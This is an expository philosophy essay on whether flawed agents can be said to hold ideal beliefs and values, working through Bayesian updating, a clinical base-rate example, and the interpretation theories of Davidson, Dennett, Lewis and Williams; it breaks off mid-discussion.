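# Ideal rational agents as a standard for attributing beliefs and values to flawed agents

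## The question, and the ideas it rests on

An ideal rational agent is an imagined agent that starts from reasonable assumptions, learns correctly from evidence, has consistent preferences and picks the actions that best serve them. On some accounts it also wants the right things. No such agent exists, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the idea to work out what a real person, an animal or a machine believes and wants. They observe behavior, and they can infer particular beliefs and wants from it only by assuming something about how well the agent reasons. For example, a woman carrying an umbrella probably expects rain, if she wants to stay dry and acts sensibly to get what she wants.

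The comparison becomes puzzling when the agent is plainly flawed. Suppose a gambler stakes the rent on a roulette number because it has not come up all night, and at that moment she cares more about winning than about her children's home. Her estimate of the chances is wrong, and most people would say her priorities are too. Her friends say "she knows better". Taken literally, they are crediting her with a correct belief and a correct value, neither of which shows in what she does. They might mean only that she falls short of a standard they hold her to, or that she would agree with them after a night's sleep. The general question is whether an agent that acts on biased assumptions and mistaken values can still coherently know the right assumptions and hold the right values.

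### Credence, utility and the ideal agent

The terms for describing belief come from Bayesian epistemology, which studies how strongly a person ought to believe things and how evidence ought to change that strength. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in it. A *prior* is the set of credences an agent has before taking some body of evidence into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences should behave like probabilities, which means they are never negative and add up to 1 across any set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true. The second is that an agent who receives evidence should *update* by conditionalization, which means setting the credence in every possibility the evidence rules out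 to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

An agent who breaks the rule about adding up exposes herself to a sure loss. Suppose her credence is 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain. She would think $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not it rains.

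Updating is easiest to do by hand in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is odds of 4 and 1% is odds of 1/99. A *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Divide the likelihood if the hypothesis is true by the likelihood if it is false, and the result, the likelihood ratio, measures the weight of the evidence. The credence after updating, the *posterior*, then follows from one multiplication:

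posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. An act's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Agents need this average because they rarely know which outcome an act will bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility." People want many things, such as money, mainly as a means. A *final value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent's whole utility function follows from her credences and the "intrinsic" utilities she attaches to whatever she ultimately cares about.

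Together, these parts make up the ideal agent in its simplest form. No human could be like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which fully checking just 140 independent beliefs for consistency means going through a 43-digit number of cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Defenders of the ideal answer that physicists start with frictionless motion and add friction later, and that a person can still be closer to the ideal or further from it. Critics doubt that an agent who never has to work anything out is recognisably a reasoner.

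### Coherent and reasonable

Under the rules above, an ideal agent could still be nearly certain that the moon is cheese, or want nothing in life except to memorise telephone numbers (Fogal uses both as examples of irrationality). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls standard decision theory a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

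Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality. *Structural rationality* is consistency among an agent's own attitudes, whatever they are about. A man is structurally irrational if he intends to buy groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on his bike. *Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to evidence and to reasons for action. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse race usually lacks it, even if her attitudes are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adds a test for telling the two apart. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income tax is legitimate, an anarchist and a social democrat can agree that he is incoherent while disagreeing about which belief he should drop. They can also judge this without knowing anything about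 his circumstances, whereas judging substantive rationality always requires some such information.

The same source describes a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today. Her evidence does not support this, but she sincerely overrates it, so her belief is unreasonable yet coherent with the rest of what she thinks. Priors can also be coherent but unreasonable. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent agent grows more confident that the next will be black and another grows less confident, because they began with different priors and both updated correctly. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one prior to the other, and Bayesians dispute whether anything else does.

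Philosophers disagree about these terms. Some, such as John Broome, use "rationality" only for coherence, while Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, defend a deep distinction between two kinds. The choice of word matters little in the gambler's case. If she believes that a roulette wheel corrects itself and wants to win above all else, staking the rent may be the choice that best fits her attitudes. Her friends credit her with a belief and a value that are *right*, which they could not derive from her coherence.

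### A doctor and a positive test

Suppose that 1% of the patients who come to a clinic with some complaint have a certain disease, and that a test for it is ten times as likely to be positive in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. The prior odds of disease are 1/99. After a positive test, multiplying by ten gives posterior odds of 10/99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and 990 don't. If the test detects 9 of the 10 and gives a false positive for 9% of the 990, or about 89 people, then only 9 of about 98 positive results come from patients with the disease.

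A doctor sees a positive result and treats the patient as though the chance of disease were 80%. To give "as though" a meaning, we need a link between credence and treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the treatment's benefits and harms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Equivalently, the doctor should treat when the odds of disease times B exceed H. If the probability of disease is 9.2%, the doctor should therefore accept only treatments whose harm to a healthy patient is less than about a tenth of their benefit to an ill one. Over many patients and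 treatments, this doctor instead prescribes everything up to a harm of four times the benefit, as an ideal agent with a credence of 80% would.

At least three explanations fit what she does:

| Explanation | Prior | Weight on a positive test | Posterior | Value of treating the ill, relative to our assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased prior | 2/7 (about 29%) | 10 | 80% | 1 |
| Overrated test | 1% | 396 | 80% | 1 |
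| Unusual values | 1% | 10 | 9.2% | 39.6 |

Each figure comes from dividing her odds of 4 by whatever we hold fixed. If we hold the test weight at 10, her prior odds must be 0.4, a probability of 2/7. If we hold the prior odds at the correct 1/99, she must give the test a weight of 396. If we hold the posterior odds at the correct 10/99, she must value treating the ill, relative to sparing the healthy, 39.6 times as much as we assumed. Combinations of these explanations also fit, because her prescriptions fix only the product of the prior odds, the test weight and the value factor. This trade-off between priors and values is quite general.

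Whether the doctor "knows better" depends on which row describes her. If her prior is biased, she lacks the ideal prior. If she overrates the test, she has the ideal prior but updates it too strongly. If her values are unusual, she has both the ideal prior and the ideal posterior, and it is debatable whether she has made any mistake. The kind of fault also varies. A biased prior is a substantive fault, like the baseball fan's, and her beliefs can still be coherent. The same is true of overrating the test, if she sincerely thinks the test is that good. But if she believes a positive result is ten times as likely in ill people as in healthy ones, and updates as though it were 396 times as likely, her credences are incoherent.

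Real doctors make errors of this size. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave 553 American primary care practitioners short case descriptions and asked how probable the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They used the answers to work out how much weight each respondent had put on the test. In a case of suspected urinary infection, the median prior was 20%, against at most 1% in the research. The median weight on a positive culture was 9, which was exactly right, and the median posterior was 80%. The error therefore looks like a biased prior. With a cardiac stress test, much of the error came from the weight, which had a median of 21, against 2 to 2.7 in the research.

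Morgan and colleagues also tried giving respondents the prior. They described a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The correct probability of having the disease after a positive result is 2%. The median answer was 95%, and Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, got the same figure from 414 doctors in Istanbul. To update from one in a thousand to 95%, someone would have to treat a positive result as about 19,000 times more likely in the ill than in the healthy, but the question implies a factor of 20. The respondents more probably left the prior out of the calculation, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect. It is unclear whether they knew the prior, though they had just read it.

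### Three readings of the ideal agent's role

On the *ideal as standard* reading, the ideal agent only helps us decide which flawed attitudes to attribute. We ask what an ideal agent would have to believe and want to prescribe as the doctor does, allow for the slips that people commonly make, and settle on a prior of, say, 2/7. We don't attribute the ideal prior of 1% to her, so "she knows better" is a criticism of her and may be false as a description of what she believes. For this reading to be true, real agents must be close enough to the ideal for us to identify their actual attitudes by this comparison, and there must be a principled way to choose among the rows of the table.

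The *ideal as possessed* is a much bolder reading, on which the doctor already has the prior of 1% and fails to act on it. Socrates denied that this kind of failure is possible. He held that nobody acts against real knowledge of what is best, and that people who seem to do so are ignorant. Aristotle, in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objected that this conflicts with experience. He distinguished using knowledge from having it without using it, as a person does who is asleep, mad or drunk. He thought it would be extraordinary to act against knowledge one is using, but not against knowledge one merely has. He added that a person can hold a general truth, such as that dry food is good for everyone, and fail to apply it to the food on the table. The respondents who read "one in a thousand" and answered 95% fit that description fairly well.

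The doctor possesses the ideal prior in this way only if some state in her now amounts to that prior, separate from whatever drives her prescriptions, and something is keeping that state from influencing what she prescribes. Her saying the right words would not show that she has such a state. Aristotle remarks that drunks can recite the verses of Empedocles, and that beginners can string together the phrases of a science they have not yet learned.

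The remaining option is the *ideal as counterfactual*, on which the doctor would have a prior of 1% after correction but does not have it now. This requires a definite process of correction with a definite result. Looking up how common the disease is might be enough to correct the doctor's prior, but it is far harder to say what correcting final values would involve. *Whose expected value?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that there is probably no uniquely privileged process of reflection.

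People easily slide from the counterfactual reading to the possessed one, because a person who would agree after a moment's thought looks much like a person who knew all along. Suppose two doctors each revise an estimate from 80% to 9.2%. The first learned something new, because she had to look up the prevalence. The second corrected herself when a colleague looked doubtful. It is tempting to say that the second doctor knew all along, but hardly anyone would say that of the first.

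### Acting in line with a prior, and knowing it

Even if a doctor prescribes exactly as an ideal agent with a prior of 1% would, that doesn't show that she knows the prior. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined Danish boys at two schools who learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly, which is the sense in which a falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies. To guide behaviour, a rule must be a cause of it, and Quine held that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it.

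Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers are implicitly guided by rules they cannot state. He did not dismiss it outright, but asked what observation could show that a speaker was implicitly following one grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences. Anyone who attributes an unspoken prior has to answer a similar question. Our doctor may be following an old teacher's rule of thumb, "after a positive result, only the mildest drugs", and have no view about how common the disease is. One practitioner in the American survey said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". If that is right, some respondents made up the priors on their forms on the spot, and those numbers did not guide how they treated patients.

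Having the right credence is still not enough for knowledge. A doctor who arrived at 1% by misreading the figures for a different disease has the ideal prior by luck. (Some philosophers reserve the term "knowledge" for full beliefs, but Moss (2018) argues that credences can be knowledge too, even a credence of 0.4 that it is raining.) A person also doesn't know everything that follows from what she knows. For example, the prime factors of 82,717 are 181 and 457. This follows from simple facts that most readers are certain of, so an ideal agent in their place would always have been certain of it, but they did not know it until now.

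Values raise a separate difficulty, because knowing that something is worth wanting is different from wanting it. The gambler may be sure that her children's home matters more than a win and still want the win more. Before saying that she *holds* the better value, rather than merely believing in it, we would look for signs that it affects what she feels or does, such as remorse in the morning or a request that the casino bar her.

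The main positions on attributing ideal attitudes differ on three points. The first is how far behaviour, even a complete record of it, can narrow down what an agent believes and wants. The second is whether the agent's inner workings, in a brain or a program, can settle what behaviour leaves open, and so whether having a belief that doesn't affect behaviour is any different from lacking it. The third is whether there is a single ideal prior, and a single set of correct final values, to attribute.

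## Rationality as part of what belief and desire are

According to *interpretationism*, an agent's beliefs and desires are just the ones that the best interpretation of the agent contains, and an interpretation is good only if the agent makes a fair amount of sense under it. If this is right, something that made no sense under any interpretation would have no beliefs, not even irrational ones. It also means that how the doctor compares with an ideal agent helps determine what her real credence is, and is not merely evidence about a separate fact inside her head.

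Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the best-known theories of this kind. All three held that some degree of rationality is part of what it is to believe or want anything, but they disagreed about how much. If belief required perfect rationality, we could credit the doctor only with the beliefs an ideal agent in her place would have, or with none.

### Why error needs a background of truth

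Davidson started from the problem of understanding a speaker whose language nobody has yet translated. An observer can notice which sentences she accepts as true, and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what she means by it and what she believes, and the observer knows neither. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) illustrates the difficulty with ketches and yawls, two kinds of sailing boat that differ in where the smaller mast stands. You and a friend watch a ketch go by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely sees the mast correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

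You can settle this because you already take it for granted that your friend sees a boat, knows what boats are and means by his other words what you mean by them. Davidson argues that an interpreter of an unknown language, who has none of this to rely on, has to start by assuming that she and the speaker generally agree. Wherever she can, she interprets the sentences the speaker accepts as ones that she herself thinks are true when the speaker accepts them. This is the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpretation should make an agent largely rational and its beliefs largely true. Davidson held that interpreters have to be charitable, because to understand other people at all, "we must count them right in most matters".

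Attributing even a single mistake to someone requires the same background. To think that your friend has mistaken a ketch for a yawl, you must credit him with many true beliefs about masts, boats and water. If he had none of these, you would have no reason to think his mistake was about a yawl. The gambler who thinks her number is due is wrong about roulette, and we can say so because she is right about the wheel, the ball, the money and the rules.

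Davidson's argument therefore limits how much error a person's beliefs can contain, though any particular belief can still be false. He told interpreters to allow for "explicable error", using common sense and science to judge which mistakes people are likely to make. A doctor who is right about patients, drugs and tests can be badly wrong about how common one disease is.

Some critics think that even the general assumption of truth is unnecessary. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, cite the philosopher Colin McGinn's reply that we can see which objects people are dealing with, and so can begin to work out what their beliefs are about, whether or not those beliefs are true. Thagard and Nisbett add that we can understand the belief of the Nuer, an African people, that the light over a swamp is spirit, without supposing that any of their belief system is true. McGinn's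 point weakens Davidson's argument because it offers another way to start interpreting people. The swamp light example is less convincing, because to know that the Nuer have a belief about the light, an anthropologist has to assume that they notice it and can tell swamps from dry land.

### Starting from what the agent ought to believe

Dennett was more interested in prediction than in translation. *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago 2006) quotes his description of his method, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For example, a cat that has often seen fish come out of a refrigerator ought to believe there is food inside and ought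 to want it, so we expect the cat to wait by the door. Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that people can discern it only by using this strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

With the word "ought", Dennett starts from the ideal agent. He told interpreters to begin by assuming that an agent believes all the relevant truths its experience has made available, and everything that follows from them, and then to revise this downward "as circumstances dictate". We would start by attributing the correct prior and posterior to a doctor who has read a table of prevalences, and would withdraw them only if her behaviour gave us reason to.

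The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that this approach doesn't work for some mistakes. In one of his examples, a newspaper vendor gives a customer the wrong change, and no sensible set of beliefs and desires seems to explain it. Dennett replied that if the vendor's brain briefly malfunctioned, or he slipped in his arithmetic, he had no reason for what he did, and we shouldn't invent one.

Jago accepts this reply for slips but not for mistakes that come from limited time or memory. He describes a chess player who could win with a certain series of moves. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so an ideal agent with his information would find the win. But he can look only a few moves ahead before his time runs out, and he loses. Nothing in him has malfunctioned, and he can give sensible reasons for his moves, yet Dennett's method predicts that he will win every time. The doctors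 who read "one in a thousand" and answered 95% are a similar problem for Dennett, because a momentary slip would not produce the same median answer in America and in Istanbul.

Revising downward is also difficult. Suppose we begin with everything an ideal agent would believe, count the steps of reasoning that each belief requires, and remove the beliefs that take too many. Jago points out that people's ability to reason is uneven. A mathematician who has worked on one theorem for months may have reached far more complex conclusions in that area than she could in a neighbouring field, so no single cut-off describes her. We also can't always tell from a list of a person's beliefs which ones were inferred from which. Suppose a man believes that it is raining, that the match is off, and that if it is raining the match is off. He may have inferred the second belief from the other two. Or he may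 have started with the first two and inferred the third, which follows from them on the logician's reading of "if".

Jago therefore has the interpreter start with what the agent has observed and a set of inference rules that such an agent typically uses. The interpreter then allows just enough steps of reasoning, on relevant topics, to explain the agent's behaviour. The agent counts as believing whatever it could reach within that many steps. Any conclusion that takes more steps is only a *commitment*. The agent does not believe it yet, but if we showed that it follows from the agent's judgments, the agent would have to accept it or give up one of them.

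This distinction suggests one defensible meaning for "she knows better". A respondent who has read the figures for the one-in-a-thousand disease is committed to the correct answer of about 2%. To reach it, she has to see that 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, and then divide 1 by 51. If she doesn't take those steps, she is still committed to the answer but doesn't believe it. But a limit on the number of correct steps doesn't explain why so many respondents answered 95%. Explaining that requires a mistaken rule that people actually follow, perhaps subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 100%.

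### How much rationality belief requires

Dennett started from perfect rationality because, if we set the standard lower, it is unclear what would tell us where to set it. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) tries to answer this by asking what makes everyday prediction work. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. He has someone throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and his opponent runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it.

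Cherniak compares three standards for being a believer. The weakest requires only that a person be willing to assent to what she believes. Sherlock Holmes could then predict nothing from his opponent's beliefs, because she might assent to "fire destroys photographs" and draw no conclusion from it. The strongest requires a believer to do everything that her beliefs and desires recommend. No human being meets that standard, so Holmes would have no beliefs to base a prediction on. Cherniak concludes that a believer must do some, but not necessarily all, of what her beliefs and desires recommend, and must also avoid doing too many things that they don't recommend. Without that second requirement, a creature that moved at random would eventually count as having any beliefs we chose to attribute to it.

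The same goes for reasoning. Suppose a woman lives below a dam, wants to stay alive, and is said to believe both that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she could never conclude that the dam will break, Cherniak would deny that she has those beliefs. But a believer need not draw every useful conclusion. In 1981 mathematicians did not know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. An ideal agent who accepted the axioms and wanted to know would have worked it out, but nobody took the mathematicians' failure to do so as a reason to deny that they accepted the axioms.

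Cherniak argues that where to set the standard depends on the creature's psychology. We know roughly which inferences people find easy, and we expect people to make those first. We also know that people don't have all their beliefs in mind at once, so two conflicting beliefs can survive for years if they come up in different situations. Cherniak uses this against Davidson, who doubted that we could ever clearly say what should convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. According to Cherniak, people often speak and act in ways that such preferences explain best. He also rejects the comparison between ideal agents and the simplified models of physics. Gases come close to obeying the ideal gas laws, but on a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, people come nowhere near an ideal reasoner. He thinks a better comparison in many situations is with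 phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once used to explain burning.

Cherniak was mainly concerned with deductive logic. A person could easily meet his standard and still have terrible priors or handle evidence badly, and experiments suggest that many people do handle it badly. Thagard and Nisbett review several of these experiments. In one, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked about two hospitals, one with an average of 15 births a day and the other with 45. Subjects thought that unusual proportions of boys were no more likely at the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days with 15 births, but on only about 7% of days with 45. In another experiment, subjects read about a particularly squalid case of someone living on welfare. Their opinion of welfare recipients fell just as far whether the researchers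 described the case as typical or highly untypical.

Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity, from "do not assume a priori that people are irrational" to "never interpret people as irrational". They defend the middle one, which allows us to judge people irrational only if we have an evidence-based account of what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly. In support, they quote Stich, who held that when we describe others as believing things, we presuppose that they resemble us in the relevant ways. On this view, only errors that we cannot imagine making ourselves undermine such a description.

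These experiments count against the strongest forms of charity, but much of Davidson's argument is compatible with them. The researchers could mark an answer wrong only by assuming that the subjects had understood the question, knew what hospitals and babies were, and meant what they wrote. Other experiments challenge Davidson's more specific claim that people are generally right about the mental causes of their own actions. Thagard and Nisbett cite studies in which people denied being influenced by things that had influenced them, and reported being influenced by things that had not. A doctor's explanation of why she prescribes as she does is evidence about her beliefs, but it can be wrong.

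Thagard and Nisbett also warn that too much charity about people's reasoning can make us uncharitable about their motives. If we assume that other people reason faultlessly and they still do harm, we will tend to conclude that they are selfish or immoral. For example, if we insist that our doctor has the correct prior and gives a positive test its correct weight, the only one of the three explanations left for her prescriptions is that she cares remarkably little about harming healthy people. Whenever we attribute ideal beliefs to a flawed agent, some other part of the interpretation has to account for what she does.

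### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his parts are made of, and how he would have moved if things had been different. We know nothing else about him in particular, and we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to advise anyone trying to get to know Karl. He assumed that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in their beliefs or desires.

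Lewis proposed six principles for solving the problem, four of which mainly concern language. The Rationalization Principle connects Karl's mind to his behaviour. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that of all the ways he could behave at a given moment, the one he chooses has the highest expected utility for him. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. A crude version of it would simply give him our own beliefs and desires. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the ways in which Karl's life might have misled him, and suggested two conditions:

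- There is a single method of learning from experience that would lead to roughly our beliefs if someone applied it to our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs if someone applied it to his.
- There is a single set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires in someone with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires in someone with his.

The word "roughly" is needed because Karl's upbringing may have affected his method and his values as well as his evidence. Lewis remarked that Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel. Under this version of charity, we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made in his place. Richard Grandy had proposed a similar rule, the *principle of humanity*, in 1973. Under this principle, we should interpret a person so that their beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world much as ours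 do, even where that makes more of the beliefs false.

For Lewis, a belief is whatever inner state plays the part that common sense gives to beliefs. Common sense includes the knowledge that people forget things, miscalculate and jump to conclusions, so it requires only that they be near enough to rational. In a later essay, Lewis dismissed the idea that anyone with beliefs and desires must be "an ideally rational *homo economicus*", and he warned against interpretations that make people too rational. An interpretation that makes the doctor perfect is therefore no better, on that account, than one that makes her fallible in an ordinary human way. Many readers have taken Lewis to mean that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible, including J. Robert G. Williams, whose own theory gives good reasons a larger part. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* argues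 that this reading is a myth.

Elliott also doubts that "interpretationist" is a good label for Lewis, who thought of beliefs and desires as real inner states that cause behaviour. On Elliott's reading, the principles of interpretation describe the normal causes and effects of those states. Lewis also did not rely on representation theorems, which derive an agent's credences and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms.

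Elliott finds two kinds of principle in Lewis's later work. *Principles of fit* link beliefs and desires to their normal causes and effects. In simplified form, a set of credences and a utility function fit a person if, whatever evidence she might receive, she would do what maximizes expected utility according to that utility function and those credences, updated on that evidence. Fit therefore depends on what she would have done given other evidence, as well as on what she actually does. A man who never meets a clown can still be afraid of clowns, because part of being afraid of them is that he would run if he met one. *Principles of humanity* limit what people can reasonably be thought to believe and want, whatever they do. For example, nobody has a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and some hypotheses are too odd for people to take seriously before seeing any evidence. Fit takes priority,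 and principles of humanity are mostly used to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

### What this means for a biased agent

The doctor example shows how the two kinds of principle work together. So far we know only how she treats patients after a positive test, and a biased prior, an overrated test and unusual values all explain that equally well. Fit also requires us to ask how she would treat patients she hasn't tested. If her prior is biased, her odds of disease are already 0.4, and she will prescribe drugs whose harm to a healthy patient is up to 40% of their benefit to an ill one. If she overrates the test, her odds before it are the correct 1/99, and she will accept harms of only up to about 1% of the benefit. If she has unusual values, her odds are also 1/99, but she multiplies the benefit by 39.6, so she will again accept harms of up to 40%.

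Her treatment of untested patients can therefore show whether she overrates the test, but it cannot distinguish a biased prior from unusual values. Further tests of any kind don't help, because each result multiplies the odds by the same factor under both explanations, so both still predict the same treatments. Other behaviour might distinguish them, such as what she would bet on how many patients in the waiting room have the disease. But Lewis expected principles of fit to leave a person's beliefs and desires very badly underdetermined, which is why he added principles of humanity.

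To apply those principles, we look at her history. Suppose that she trained at a specialist hospital where other doctors sent their most worrying cases, and that about 29% of the patients she saw there with this complaint had the disease. Anyone who learned from that experience in a normal way, without thinking about how the patients had got there, would end up with a prior of about 29%, and we probably would have too. But nothing in her life would explain why she cared so little about harming healthy people. Lewis's theory therefore attributes ordinary values to her, along with the biased prior, an understandable error, rather than the ideal prior of 1%.

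If she had instead spent twenty years in an ordinary clinic where one patient in a hundred had the disease, the same theory would give us some reason to attribute to her a prior of 1%. If she also left untested patients alone, we should conclude that she has the correct prior and overrates the test. We would attribute the correct prior to her because of her evidence and behaviour, not because an ideal agent would have it.

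Lewis does attribute something close to an ideal to a person's starting point. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he describes a person's attitudes as coming from a "reasonable initial credence function" and a reasonable system of basic values, which her experience then shapes. The doctor who trained at the specialist hospital may have started out with sensible views about how to learn from experience, so her deepest priors could be fine even though years of misleading evidence have made her prior for this disease wrong. But she can't work out how common the disease is from sensible starting points alone. Those starting points are also reasonable only by ordinary human standards, which an agent can meet without having the best possible priors.

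Values work in the same way. When the gambler stakes the rent, we could say that she cares more about winning than about her children's home. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should first look for an explanation in which her basic values are like ours. Many people mistakenly believe that a number is due, and if she believes it strongly enough, she may be staking the rent partly for her children's sake. We would then have reason to say that she has the right final value but a false belief about how to serve it. If she would still make the bet after we had convinced her that past spins don't affect the next one, this explanation fails, and we would have to say that at that moment she cares more about winning.

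### Having a belief that does not show

Lewis and Davidson both leave some room for a person to have the correct belief or value while consistently acting as if she did not, though nothing described so far allows for this.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, corrected one point in his original theory. He had tried to interpret Karl on his own, but now thought that we should interpret human beings in general and then apply the result to Karl. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain physical state means that the machine has the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective 58C might get into that state without the usual effects, and if we looked at that machine alone, we would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis thought that the defective calculator still has the number in its register, because that is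 what the state means in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool, even though nothing he does suggests it, because his brain is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings.

On this view, a doctor could have a prior of 1% that has no effect on her prescriptions, if she were in the state that normally makes people act on such a prior. Lewis insisted that such cases must be exceptions, because what a state usually does determines which belief it is. We would also need evidence that she is in that state and not in the one for a prior of 29%, and the fact that an ideal agent would have the 1% prior is not evidence that she does.

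Davidson was puzzled by people who act against their own better judgment or deceive themselves, because he thought that having a mind requires being largely rational. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", since only a creature that can reason can reason badly. Marcia Cavell sets out his solution in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Normally, a desire that causes an action is also a reason for it, which the person weighs against her other reasons. In irrational cases, the desire causes the action without counting as a reason in her overall judgment. To explain this, Davidson divides the mind into partly independent groups of beliefs, desires and memories. A person can then hold two contradictory beliefs, as long as she keeps them apart and never believes the contradiction itself.

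The philosopher John Heil thought that dividing the mind was unnecessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example of someone who insults a student against his own better judgment, and rejects Heil's conclusion. In Heil's view, the person's desire to insult the student is stronger than the weight he gives it when he decides what he has most reason to do. On both accounts, the person really does hold the better judgment when he acts against it.

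The gambler might be like this. If she thinks, as she puts down the money, that she should be taking it home, then "she knows better" is literally true of her. Davidson can say so because the judgment fits with the rest of what she thinks and does, such as paying the rent in other months and hiding her losses from her family. The doctor from the specialist hospital, by contrast, has only one estimate of how common the disease is. She is not failing to act on a better one, and dividing her mind into parts would not supply it.

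## Interpreting an agent as responsive to good reasons

Lewis wanted an interpretation to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, but he explained this "ought" with little more than examples, such as not craving a saucer of mud. J. Robert G. Williams explains it in terms of reasons. On his theory, the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. A good interpretation shows her not only being consistent, but also believing what her evidence supports and acting for reasons that really count in favour of what she does.

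This might seem to show that the gambler's friends are right. If we have to interpret her as being as responsive to good reasons as possible, perhaps we have to credit her with the right beliefs about roulette and the right priorities. Whether that follows depends on how the theory treats mistakes.

### From thermostats to beliefs

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a short summary of his book of that name, starts from a thermostat containing a metal strip that bends as the room gets warmer. A given bend represents a given temperature because the strip's function is to bend that far at that temperature. Williams thinks that perceptions represent the world in roughly this way. Beliefs are harder to explain because they can be false even when everything is working properly. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but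 it falls down. To explain what beliefs and desires are about, Williams therefore also appeals to facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies and which actions her beliefs and desires justify.

Adam Pautz gives an example in his review of the book for *Mind*. Someone throws a rock at Sally and she steps aside. We would naturally say that she believed the rock was coming towards her and wanted it to miss. But stepping aside would also make sense if she believed the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that moving would magically turn it round. Williams rejects this second interpretation because Sally has no reason to want the pain and every reason to believe what she sees. As Pautz notes, Sally can still have irrational beliefs and desires on this theory, because the correct interpretation only keeps them to a minimum.

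### A world that stops at the horizon

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) shows that consistency alone would do little to settle what an agent believes and values. In its example, Karl sees banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw, and he hits the near end so that they will fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in an ordinary world. But suppose he is almost certain that the familiar world stops a few hundred miles away, with only void beyond. Suppose also that he wants to be rich in a world like that and doesn't care what happens in worlds where there is something beyond. He would then have just as good a reason to hit the seesaw.

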